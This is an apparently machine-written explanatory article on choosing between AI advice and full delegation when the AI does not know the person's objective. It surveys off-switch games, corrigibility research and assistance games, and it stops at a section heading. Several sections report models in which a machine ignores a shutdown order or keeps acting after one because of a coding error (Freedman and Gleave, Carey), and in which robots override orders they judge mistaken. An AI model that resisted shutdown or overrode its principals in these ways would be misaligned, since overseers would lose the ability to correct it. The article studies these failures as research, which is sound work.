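# AI advice versus full delegation when the AI does not know the objective

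## What is being compared, and why the objective is hidden

A person can take an artificial intelligence (AI) system's advice on a task or hand the task over to it. In advisory assistance, the AI recommends or comments, and the person chooses and carries out every action. In full delegation, the AI chooses and carries out the actions, and no human approves, questions or vetoes them. Choosing between the two is fairly easy when the AI has an exact description of a good result. It is much harder when the objective is hidden, meaning that the AI cannot observe what the person wants and has to infer it from instructions, behaviour or answers to questions.

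Planning a day trip shows the difference. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) uses this task in a simulated experiment. A traveller picks from 100 places, each with a location, a visit length, an admission price and a few topics from a list of 20. The trip has to fit into 12 hours. Its value depends on how well its topics match the traveller's interests and how much the traveller minds paying, neither of which the assistant knows at the start.

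With an adviser, the traveller builds the itinerary. The assistant asks "have you considered the aquarium?", and the traveller adds the aquarium or ignores the suggestion. Either reaction is a clue to the traveller's tastes, and a bad suggestion wastes only the moment it takes to read. With full delegation, the assistant has to learn those tastes first. It might ask the traveller to compare pairs of finished trips, or watch the traveller plan for a while, and then plan the day alone. If it has misjudged the traveller's attitude to prices, the mistake enters the itinerary unchecked. De Peuter and Kaski conclude that a system that acts alone has to be more cautious than one that advises, because it cannot count on the person to stop a bad decision. But they add that advice is only safe if the person is likely to reject bad advice.

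### Between advice and full delegation

Many arrangements fall between these two. Engineers have graded automation at least since Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places at the start of a long line of such scales. For AI agents, meaning AI systems that can take actions such as browsing the web or running code, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels and name each after the user's role. Applied to the day trip, they look roughly like this:

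| User's role | How the day trip would go | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The traveller plans, and the agent helps on request | Advisory assistance, if the traveller also makes every change |
| Collaborator | Traveller and agent divide the planning, and the traveller can edit or take over any part | Partial delegation |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the traveller about tastes and priorities | Partial delegation |
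| Approver | The agent plans alone and stops for a yes or no before a step such as paying | Partial delegation |
| Observer | The agent plans and books everything, and the traveller has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch | Full delegation |

Partial delegation covers everything between advice and full delegation. The AI acts, but it asks questions, waits for approval or hands some decisions back. A clarification is a question about something the instructions leave open, and deferral means leaving a decision to the person instead of acting.

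The middle levels differ in how much the AI can learn from the person. In Feng and colleagues' running example, an agent writes a research report. An agent that consults its user might ask what the report should look like, while an agent that only needs approval picks a format and asks for confirmation. Confirming takes the user less effort than answering, but it gives the agent less information. Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users may approve without looking, in which case the arrangement works like full delegation. They also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since a very capable agent can still check with its user before every step. The choice of arrangement therefore remains even as models improve.

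Many people seem to want something between advice and full delegation. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. The average wish for automation was strongest for travel, but only 21.1% of the travel responses asked for the AI to do the entire task. When respondents described in their own words how the AI should work, about a quarter of the usable answers combined help with autonomous execution. One person wanted an agent to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Such requests were uncommon, with only 8.8% of the answers explicitly reserving review or a final say.

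### Four ways an objective can be hidden

An AI may not know a person's objective because the person can't put it into words, hasn't stated it, is keeping it private or hasn't formed it yet. The remedy depends on which of these is true, and so does the choice between advice and full delegation.

A tacit objective is one the person can apply but not describe. The traveller recognises a good trip on sight but could not write down the rule. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts to estimate how much of people's shared preferences written criteria can capture in fields such as law, journalism and fiction. They trained some models on the texts themselves and others only on scores for criteria that fit into a program or a written rubric, then compared how well each predicted the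 judgments. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The researchers ruled out several other explanations for the remainder, but do not claim that it is tacit knowledge. Their method also counts purely personal taste as noise, so we can infer little from the figures about a single traveller.

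Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, did study individuals. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose from 13 new pairs. An agent that saw a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, against 71% for an agent that saw the written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions, provided they came from the less obvious questions. When an AI model wrote the instructions from the person's choices, accuracy rose to 73%, so adequate instructions were possible but people had trouble writing them. People also had trouble telling which agent predicted them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the right one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

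The gap of three percentage points is small, and lotteries are much simpler than holidays. Still, the result favours arrangements in which the AI sees people choose. People who get advice make such choices anyway, whereas someone who delegates fully has to supply them beforehand.

An unsaid objective is one the person could easily state but did not. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Omissions like this are common. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window revealed all of it only 34% of the time.

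AI systems can fill some of these gaps by guessing. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on three tasks, including travel advice, and left out requirements that human annotators had judged important. The models met 41.1% of the missing requirements almost perfectly, but the figure was 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but later models also miss unstated requirements. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) ran 16 models through 205 scenarios with unstated constraints, and the best model passed 48.3%. Stating every requirement does not fully solve the problem either, because Yang and colleagues found that performance could drop by 19% as the list of requirements grew.

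Asking the person to clarify works well here, since they know the answer, but it is hard for the AI to detect that it needs to ask. An AI adviser gets some help from the person, who sees the layover before buying the ticket and objects.

A private objective is one the person knows but prefers to withhold, such as the highest price a traveller would pay. Privacy concerns keep some people from using AI at all. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 79% of US adults who never use chatbots gave worry about the use of their personal information as a reason. People who do use chatbots seem to weigh privacy against usefulness. The students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tended to disclose sensitive details when they thought the chatbot needed them for its answer.

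Delegation can reveal a person's private objective even if the person never states it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones for a customer whose description, such as "a consultant who travels a lot", mentioned no budget. A second AI system read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the most the customer would pay. Over a range of $50 to $500, its estimates rose by about a dollar for every dollar increase in the intended maximum, with an average error of $48. When the shopping agent instead had a numerical budget and orders to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar. The agent revealed the customer's situation through the way it shopped, and it revealed more when it played the customer's part better.

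An adviser that never talks to the seller does not open this channel, although people may reveal just as much when they shop for themselves. Alavi and Nozari did not test this. Advice also does not protect the user from the assistant itself, which can steer the user through recommendations alone. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for personal agents that recommend more expensive options to users they infer to be wealthy.

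Finally, the person may not have formed the objective yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay with "a unique tone" but does not know which tone when the assistant asks. The user realises that the essay should be restrained but still revealing only after seeing one draft that feels too emotional and another that feels too distant. A clarifying question fails here because the user has no answer yet. Kim and colleagues trained models to offer contrasting options instead, and in simulations these models usually uncovered more of what the user would come to want. Their trial with 75 people is weaker evidence. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, against 80% for the untrained model, a difference of roughly one person in groups of about 25.

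*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values rather than finding them ready-made. If so, a person who has not yet formed an objective may have nothing definite for the AI to infer, and the options the AI shows will influence what they end up wanting. Full delegation skips the stage at which the person would work out what they want, while advice keeps that stage but gives the AI some power over the result.

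### Fit, effort and retained competence

Fit is how well the result meets the person's own objective, which for the day trip is the traveller's enjoyment weighed against their dislike of high prices. De Peuter and Kaski measure human effort by counting every action the traveller takes and every question they answer. This is convenient but crude, since comparing two complete itineraries takes longer than accepting one museum. Retained competence is how well the person performs the task, or judges the AI's work, without AI help. Deskilling is the loss of that competence through lack of practice, as distinct from never acquiring it. Feng and colleagues see lower levels of AI autonomy as better suited to people who are still learning, because at those levels they keep doing the work.

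A task score measures at most the first of these. Suppose full delegation yields a trip worth 80 points to the traveller after 5 questions, and advice yields one worth 90 after 30 decisions. Advice scores 10 points higher but takes 25 more interactions, so a traveller who would give up more than 0.4 points to avoid one interaction is better off delegating. Neither the score nor the number of interactions measures whether the traveller could plan the next trip alone, or would notice if the assistant planned it badly. The ability to notice bad planning also affects fit, because advice is safe only for someone who can recognise bad advice.

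A score can mislead even as a measure of fit. A test that states the objective in full removes the difficulty being studied. And in Ellis and Huang's experiment, an agent with no information about the person still predicted 65% of the choices, because people often choose alike, so a score of 71% is only six points above that baseline. Feng and colleagues suggest a better kind of test, in which a user is available and the evaluator increases the user's involvement until the agent reaches a set standard. The result would then account for the user's effort, though not for competence.

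### Inferring a goal from choices

To give useful advice or to act well alone, an assistant has to turn what it sees into a belief about the hidden objective. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the earlier probability of each possible goal by the probability of the observed choice under that goal, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(goal | choice) = P(choice | goal) × P(goal) / P(choice)

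Suppose the traveller loves either art or gardens, and the assistant initially assigns each a probability of 50%. The traveller picks a museum over a botanical garden. If art lovers do this 90% of the time and garden lovers 30% of the time, the probability that the traveller loves art rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 90%.

The figures of 90% and 30% have to come from somewhere. They come from a human model, the assistant's assumption about how a person's actions and answers depend on what the person wants. The most common one treats people as noisily rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, and their errors are rarer the more they cost. In symbols, the probability of choosing option a is

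P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

where U(a) is the option's utility, or value to the person, and β (beta) sets how reliable the person is. Dividing by the sum over all available options turns these quantities into probabilities. If the museum is worth 2 to an art lover and the garden 1, then with β = 1 the art lover picks the museum 73% of the time. With β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and with β = 3 the figure is 95%. Leaving β at 1 and widening the gap in value from 1 to 3 also gives 95%, which is the sense in which costly errors are rarer.

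Assuming the wrong β does harm. Suppose a garden lover, whose values are the reverse of the art lover's, has a true β of 1 and so picks the museum 27% of the time. An assistant that sees this person pick the museum and assumes β = 3 will be 95% sure the person is an art lover, when 73% would be justified. An adviser with this belief wastes a few suggestions, while an agent with full control may fill the day with museums. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful when a system infers what people want. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary with how reliable each judgment is likely to be.

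No value of β fully describes errors that lean in one direction. If a traveller never considers places far from the current route, anyone using this model will conclude that the traveller dislikes them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point to a deeper limit. Armstrong and Mindermann established in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot rule out that a person is systematically choosing what they like least. Reversing the signs of β and of every utility in the formula leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so some assumption about people has to come from outside the data.

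The two tools apply to much more than picking from a list. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show that correcting a robot or switching it off is also a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. Assistance games, formal models in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows, depend on this kind of inference. An adviser gets another observation each time the traveller accepts or ignores a suggestion. Partial delegation also provides some observations, through answers, edits and vetoes. Under full delegation, the observations stop at the handover, and the assistant has to rely on what it believed at that moment.

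## Theory: when a machine unsure of the objective should leave the decision to a person

The simplest formal model of the choice between acting and asking covers a single decision. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) designed it in *The Off-Switch Game* to find out when a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) note in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the model fits any situation in which a machine can leave a decision to a person.

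The machine has one action in mind, such as booking a particular day trip. The action is worth U to the person, and U can be negative. The person knows U but cannot describe it to the machine, which has only a probability distribution over the possible values. The machine's goal is to maximise value for the person. It moves first and has three options:

- Act: carry out the action at once, which yields U.
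- Stop: do nothing, which yields 0.
- Propose and wait: announce the action and let the person either allow it, which yields U, or stop it, which yields 0.

Acting at once is full delegation of this one decision, while proposing an action and waiting is partial delegation, with the person as approver. The game does not include pure advice, because the machine carries out whatever the person allows and the person has no other action to choose.

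### The value of waiting

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth the average of π(U) × U over the machine's belief, written E[π(U) × U]. Without asking, the machine does best to act if the average of U is positive and to stop otherwise. The value of waiting is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes a perfectly rational person, who allows every action with a positive U and stops every action with a negative one. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting always yields U and stopping always yields 0, so neither can beat waiting. Waiting is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both signs, even if it assigns 99% to U being positive, because the person will stop the action in the remaining 1% of cases. The theorem is related to a standard result in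 decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. Here the information is the person's answer, which reveals the sign of U.

Waiting for the person's answer helps only if that answer depends on U. If a person approved 70% of proposals at random, waiting would be worth 0.7 × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting, worth E[U], and stopping, worth 0.

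Corollary 1 concerns a machine that is certain of U. Such a machine should act if U is positive and stop if U is negative, so waiting for the person's decision only adds the risk that the person chooses wrongly. Waiting is therefore as good as the best alternative if the person never errs, and worse otherwise. A machine can gain from waiting only if it is uncertain about what the person wants and the person's decisions are reasonably good.

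### How many mistakes are too many

Suppose the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The action is probably good, but there is a 31% chance that it does harm. Acting at once is worth the mean, 1. A person who never errs allows the good 69% of cases, which are worth 2.02 on average, and stops the rest. Waiting is then worth about 1.396. The general formula for a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ is

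E[max(U, 0)] = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value and φ is the height of its bell curve there. The gain of 0.396 is the harm that the person prevents. Asking also takes the person's time and attention, so waiting pays only if it costs less than 0.396, measured in the same units as U.

Now let the person decide wrongly with probability e, whatever is at stake. A wrong decision either stops a good action or allows a bad one, and both lose the absolute value of U, which averages 1.791. Waiting is therefore worth

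1.396 − 1.791 × e

and acting at once becomes better when e exceeds 0.396/1.791, or about 22%. Errors also reduce what the machine should be willing to pay for an answer. With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 1.216, so it pays only if asking costs less than 0.216.

The break-even error rate depends heavily on how unsure the machine is. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, it drops to about 7%. The table keeps the mean at 1 throughout:

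| Standard deviation of U | Chance that the action does harm | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Highest cost worth paying for a faultless answer | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.004 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 16% | 1.083 | 0.083 | 7% |
| 2 | 31% | 1.396 | 0.396 | 22% |
| 4 | 40% | 2.145 | 1.145 | 35% |

A machine that is nearly sure should rarely ask, since even a very careful person makes more than one mistake in 250 decisions. If the mean is 0, the break-even rate is 50%, so the machine should ask anyone who is right more than half the time, provided asking has no other downside. The calculation holds e fixed, although a person who stops practising a task may get worse at judging it.

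It also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally common. Wängberg and colleagues drop this assumption and allow any distribution of U. In their version, waiting is better than acting if the harm the person prevents by rejecting bad proposals is greater than the benefit lost when they reject good ones. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, the person can prevent at most 0.396 of harm on average and block at most 1.396 of benefit. Someone who rejects more than 28% of good proposals therefore makes waiting worse than acting, even if they reject every bad one. If the person approves everything, waiting is worth the same as acting, minus whatever is lost by asking.

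### When costly mistakes are rarer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not use a fixed error rate. Their imperfect person is noisily rational, and with only two options the formula for such a person's choices becomes

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × U))

Their paper divides by β instead of multiplying by it, so a high β there means an unreliable person. In the form used here, with β = 0.5, the person makes the wrong decision 49% of the time when 0.1 is at stake and 12% of the time when 4 is at stake.

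Their Theorem 2 splits the value of waiting into a benefit and a cost:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The term π′(U) measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action when it is slightly more valuable. A correction is any answer that overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost if corrections came at random. The first term is the value gained because they don't, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the person's answers follow U.

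For a positive mean, waiting is better than acting at once in this model when β is greater than 2μ/σ², which is 0.5 in the main example and 2 when the standard deviation is 1. At those values, the person errs in 31% and 16% of all decisions, exactly the chances that acting at once would do harm. A noisily rational person is worth asking as long as they are wrong less often than the machine would be by acting at once. A person with a fixed error rate has to meet a stricter standard, 22% instead of 31% in the main example, because their mistakes are as common in important decisions as in trivial ones.

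The right threshold therefore depends on which mistakes people make, and neither model is realistic for everyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's objective is fairly clear and the toddler's judgment is very poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Wängberg and colleagues mention split-second stock trading, where a person cannot process the data in time.

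In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a machine serves many customers and gets a noisy estimate of what each one wants. The results were best when the machine was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. An overconfident machine is hard to correct. Making the machine more uncertain than its evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but left the customers worse off, because a machine that discounts good evidence proposes worse actions. This loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

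The game also assumes that the machine can learn about the objective only from the person's answer. If the machine had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

### What questions cost

In the original game, asking is free and happens once. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, change both assumptions. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games, and a corrigible machine is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.)

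The game first runs for 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The machine proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. In a one-round game, the machine should obey. With 99 rounds left, a machine that maximises value should instead stay on, skip the rest of the round and propose the other action in the next one. This is partly because the person can only approve the action or order a shutdown. If the person can also answer "wait", meaning "not this action, but stay on", they can reject the bad action without ending the game, and the machine again has no reason to ignore a shutdown order.

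A person can judge one booking more easily than a plan with many branches, so their error rate probably rises with the size of the proposal. The machine could break the plan into small steps and ask about each one, but then the number of questions grows with the length of the task. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut down each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. This robot would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. In the worked example, a question about a routine step with a standard deviation of 0.5 is worth asking only if the burden of asking is less than 0.004. The best policy is usually partial delegation, in which the machine asks about some steps and not others.

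*The Oversight Game* (2025) studies this balance over a sequence of linked situations in which the agent repeatedly chooses between acting and asking. The off-switch game is the special case with a single decision. The agent's incentive to ask comes from rewards through which it learns when oversight is worthwhile, not from built-in doubt about the person's objective. Assistance games also extend over many steps, but they keep that doubt.

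### A machine that learns from the person's choices

So far the machine's belief about U has been taken as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the machine forms that belief. The person first sends the machine a message consisting of choices between pairs of options. In the paper's example, a cook compares risottos with different amounts of butter. The machine estimates the cook's tastes from these comparisons and then considers a new recipe. It can make the new recipe, do nothing, or let the cook choose between the new recipe and the best one the cook already knows. The last option is closer to advice than the original game, because the person has an alternative of their own.

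The cook is boundedly rational, so their choices are sensible but limited by their attention or their ability to tell options apart. Benavoli and colleagues first model this as random noise added to the value of each recipe, much like noisy rationality. The earlier results still hold. A machine with some uncertainty should always defer to a rational cook. With an imperfect cook, it should defer only if its uncertainty is large enough to justify the risk of error, and a machine with no uncertainty should never defer.

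If sending a message carries any penalty, a machine that is certain of the objective should not defer, even to a perfectly rational cook. Corollary 1 allowed a tie in that case, and the penalty breaks it. The penalty is hard to quantify because comparisons show the order of the cook's preferences but not their scale. The designer therefore has to decide how much better a risotto must taste to justify one more question. The break-even penalty of 0.396 in the worked example depends on such a common scale.

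Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that kept only its single best estimate of those tastes never deferred. Three machines that used different approximations of their remaining uncertainty did defer, and they made broadly similar decisions. The first result follows from the theory, since a single estimate with no margin of error amounts to certainty, but it shows that a system can be certain in this sense after only 30 noisy comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend against building such systems with models that provide no measure of uncertainty.

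### Options the person cannot rank

All of this assumes that the person can rank the options, even if noisily. Benavoli and colleagues consider a cook who cannot tell two recipes apart unless their values differ by more than some limit. When the difference is smaller, the cook answers "both". Deferring then has a pair of possible values rather than a single one, one for each recipe, each reduced by a small penalty for the cook's imprecision.

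To decide whether to defer, the machine now needs a rule for comparing a pair of values with a single value. Under a cautious rule, it defers only if the lower value is at least as good as the best it could get alone. A more permissive rule requires this only of the higher value, so it leads to more deferral. The theory doesn't determine which rule is right, which is a problem for people who have not yet formed an objective, since they will often be unable to rank what the machine shows them.

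A similar gap appears when the person cares about several things, such as enjoyment and price, and has no fixed way to trade them off. One option then clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. Benavoli and colleagues show that deferring to a rational person is never clearly beaten. But in many cases none of acting, stopping and deferring clearly beats another, so the model does not determine which to choose. Benavoli and colleagues expect machines to defer more often here, because several objectives are harder to estimate than one, but they have not proved it.

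### When the person sees less than the machine

Theorem 1 requires the person to have good judgment and to know whether the action is good. The second condition often fails when the machine has information that the person lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a machine may then do better by acting without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational.

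In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. An AI assistant writes code that works on only one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
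| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1, because the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to answer without knowing the type of code. The user refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is 1, compared with 1/2 if the assistant never asks. The best arrangement is for the assistant to run the old type of code without asking and to ask only about the new type, which can crash the computer. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the expected payoff rises to 7/4.

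Part of the gain comes from what the user learns from being asked. A user who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the question that the code is of the new type. If the assistant could tell the user the type directly, the user could decide every case correctly, for an expected payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can make every decision without loss. A side that already knows everything relevant that the other knows can also make every decision without loss.

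Between these extremes, an assistant should sometimes, counterintuitively, ask less often when the user is better informed. Garber and colleagues construct an example. When the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, for an expected payoff of 1. When the user can see the full number, the assistant should ask about one type of code and run the other at once, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. The user's new knowledge makes it better to ask only about the type of code where asking helps most. How often an assistant defers is therefore not a good measure of how well it serves the person's wishes. However, these are small, constructed examples, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

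A question works as a warning only if the person reads it as one. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyzes what happens if the person doesn't. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken, and the supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that a bracket is broken. The robot's sensors show that it is broken. Asking reduces the payoff by 100.

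The supervisor expects the action to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so they will approve it if they treat the question as routine. The robot then gains nothing by asking, and if it maximises expected value, it goes ahead and topples the stack. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when something is wrong, the supervisor will stop the action. Tong's robot is also unsure whether the supervisor minds such accidents. Under the shared understanding, asking is worthwhile if the probability that the supervisor minds is above 100/840, or about 12%.

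Tong concludes that designers should make questions credible as warnings, for example by keeping them rare. This adds to the case against constant requests for approval, which take up the supervisor's attention and also lead the supervisor to learn that a question is not a sign of any particular danger. Over repeated rounds, the supervisor could instead learn about the danger from accidents, but only after they have happened.

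### Should a machine obey a mistaken order?

In the off-switch game, the machine proposes an action and the person decides whether to allow it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reverses these roles. At each step, a person orders an action and a robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else. Only the person knows the reward, which is a weighted sum of features of each action, such as the price and length of a trip. The robot infers the weights from the orders. The paper compares this robot with one that always obeys, and calls the difference in expected reward the autonomy advantage.

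If the robot's model of the person is correct, the advantage of inferring what the person wants over simply obeying is never negative. An obedient robot carries out every mistaken order, while an inferring robot can use many past orders to work out what the person was aiming for and correct the occasional slip. If the person never makes mistakes, the best policy is to obey every time. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly, because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

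The result changes if the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated people who cared about ten features and gave the robot a model with either too few or too many. With irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more often than one with the correct model, and it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. With missing features, it obeyed less often than it should have, and could leave the person worse off than a robot that always obeyed.

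Suppose a traveller with a bad knee keeps ordering an assistant to replace towers with museums, and the assistant's model covers topics and prices but not stairs. No set of weights on topic and price fits the orders well, so the assistant treats some of them as mistakes and books a tower. An adviser with the same faulty model would suggest the tower, but the traveller would turn it down. This problem is especially likely when the objective is tacit, because nobody can list all the features that matter to the person.

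The harm from misjudging the person's reliability also depends on how the robot learns. The robot that would be optimal under a correct model combines the person's orders with its prior beliefs, and it can choose different actions if it misjudges their reliability. A simpler robot uses maximum likelihood, choosing only the weights that make the observed orders most probable. For this robot, a wrong reliability level scales all the weights by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. It is also at least as likely to follow a person's first order as any other robot that acts on inferred weights. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer it to the theoretically optimal robot.

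Milli and colleagues also use this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether seeing each order alone would have led it to choose the same action. A maximum-likelihood robot with an adequate model should nearly always choose the action it was ordered to take. If it often would have chosen differently, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

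Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that such a check can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose a robot's software treats a good action and a bad action as the same action, and always performs the bad one. If the person orders the good action every time, the robot predicts these orders perfectly, passes the check and then performs the bad action indefinitely.

Carey also shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to stop. In one example, a safe action is worth 1, while a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the machine calculate the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says, even if ordered to shut down, because it treats its reward function as certain and no order can change that. This happens in 5% of games and loses 2.5 when averaged over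 all games, more than the machine could earn in the rest. If the shutdown order instead overrides the machine's calculation, the person can use the machine safely and expect to gain 0.9. Even then, a faulty machine may find a way to avoid the situations in which the override works.

Freedman and Gleave accept the objection but point out that any method can fail if engineers implement it wrongly. They see a trade-off between serving the person well when the model is right and avoiding disaster when it is wrong, and think practical systems need some of both. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system and that the machine has no incentive to remove. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown separately from the task. It requires that the machine never block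 a shutdown the person wants or cause one the person doesn't want, and that its preferences about shutdown stay independent of its other preferences.

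## Assistance games: learning the objective while acting

The off-switch game covers a single decision about a single proposed action. An assistance game covers a whole task, in which the person and the assistant both act and the assistant learns what the person wants along the way. Its parts, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set them out in *AssistanceZero*, are:

- a set of states s, such as every possible half-finished itinerary
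- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant
- a set of possible goals θ (theta), one of which is the person's
- a probability distribution over starting states and goals
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the two sides act
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the person's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R and the goal, and which both sides share
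- a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The person chooses actions knowing the state and the goal. The assistant knows only the state and the history of what both sides have done. Together they try to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards:

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)]

The assistant's success depends on the person's real goal, which the assistant never sees. This differs from the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, where a system can also gain by making bad work look good.

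### Why the best assistant asks, waits and starts with the safe parts

Suppose the person follows a fixed, known policy, which gives the probability of each action under each goal θ. The assistant can then treat the person as part of the environment, and the person's actions as evidence about θ. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best assistant for such a person is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of planning by a single agent that cannot observe everything relevant to its decisions.

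The assistant keeps a belief b about the goal and updates it by Bayes' rule after each human action. It then takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, b, a_R) = E[R] + γ × E[V(s′, b′)]

where V is the value of continuing in the best possible way from the next state and the next belief. The first term is the immediate reward. The second gives the assistant a reason to get better information before it commits itself. The formula contains no rule about asking or waiting, but both follow from it.

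A small version of the day trip shows how. The traveller is equally likely to love either art or gardens. The assistant has two steps left and two jobs to do. Booking the train is worth 2 whatever the traveller's taste. Buying a ticket is worth 4 if it matches that taste and −4 if it doesn't. During the first step, the traveller also picks a first stop. As in the earlier example, art lovers choose the museum 90% of the time and garden lovers 30%. There is no discounting.

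If the assistant buys the ticket first, it has to guess. The ticket is then worth 0 on average, and the total is 2. If it books the train first, it sees the traveller's choice before buying the ticket. In 60% of cases the traveller chooses a museum, which makes it 75% likely that the goal is art, so a museum ticket is worth 2 on average. In the other 40% the traveller chooses a garden, which makes it 87.5% likely that the goal is gardens, so a garden ticket is worth 3 on average. Across both cases the ticket is worth 2.4 on average, and the total is 4.4. The assistant should therefore start with the job that every possible goal has in common.

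If the train were already booked, the assistant should do nothing for one step, as long as the loss from the delay is less than 2.4. A question that reveals the traveller's taste with certainty raises the value of the ticket from 2.4 to 4, so it is worth asking if the traveller's loss from being asked is less than 1.6. If the traveller's own choice revealed nothing, a question would be worth up to 4, so watching people act can replace some questions.

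This calculation is easy with two goals and two steps. In general it is intractable, because the assistant has to plan over every belief it might form. Before 2025, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

### AssistanceZero

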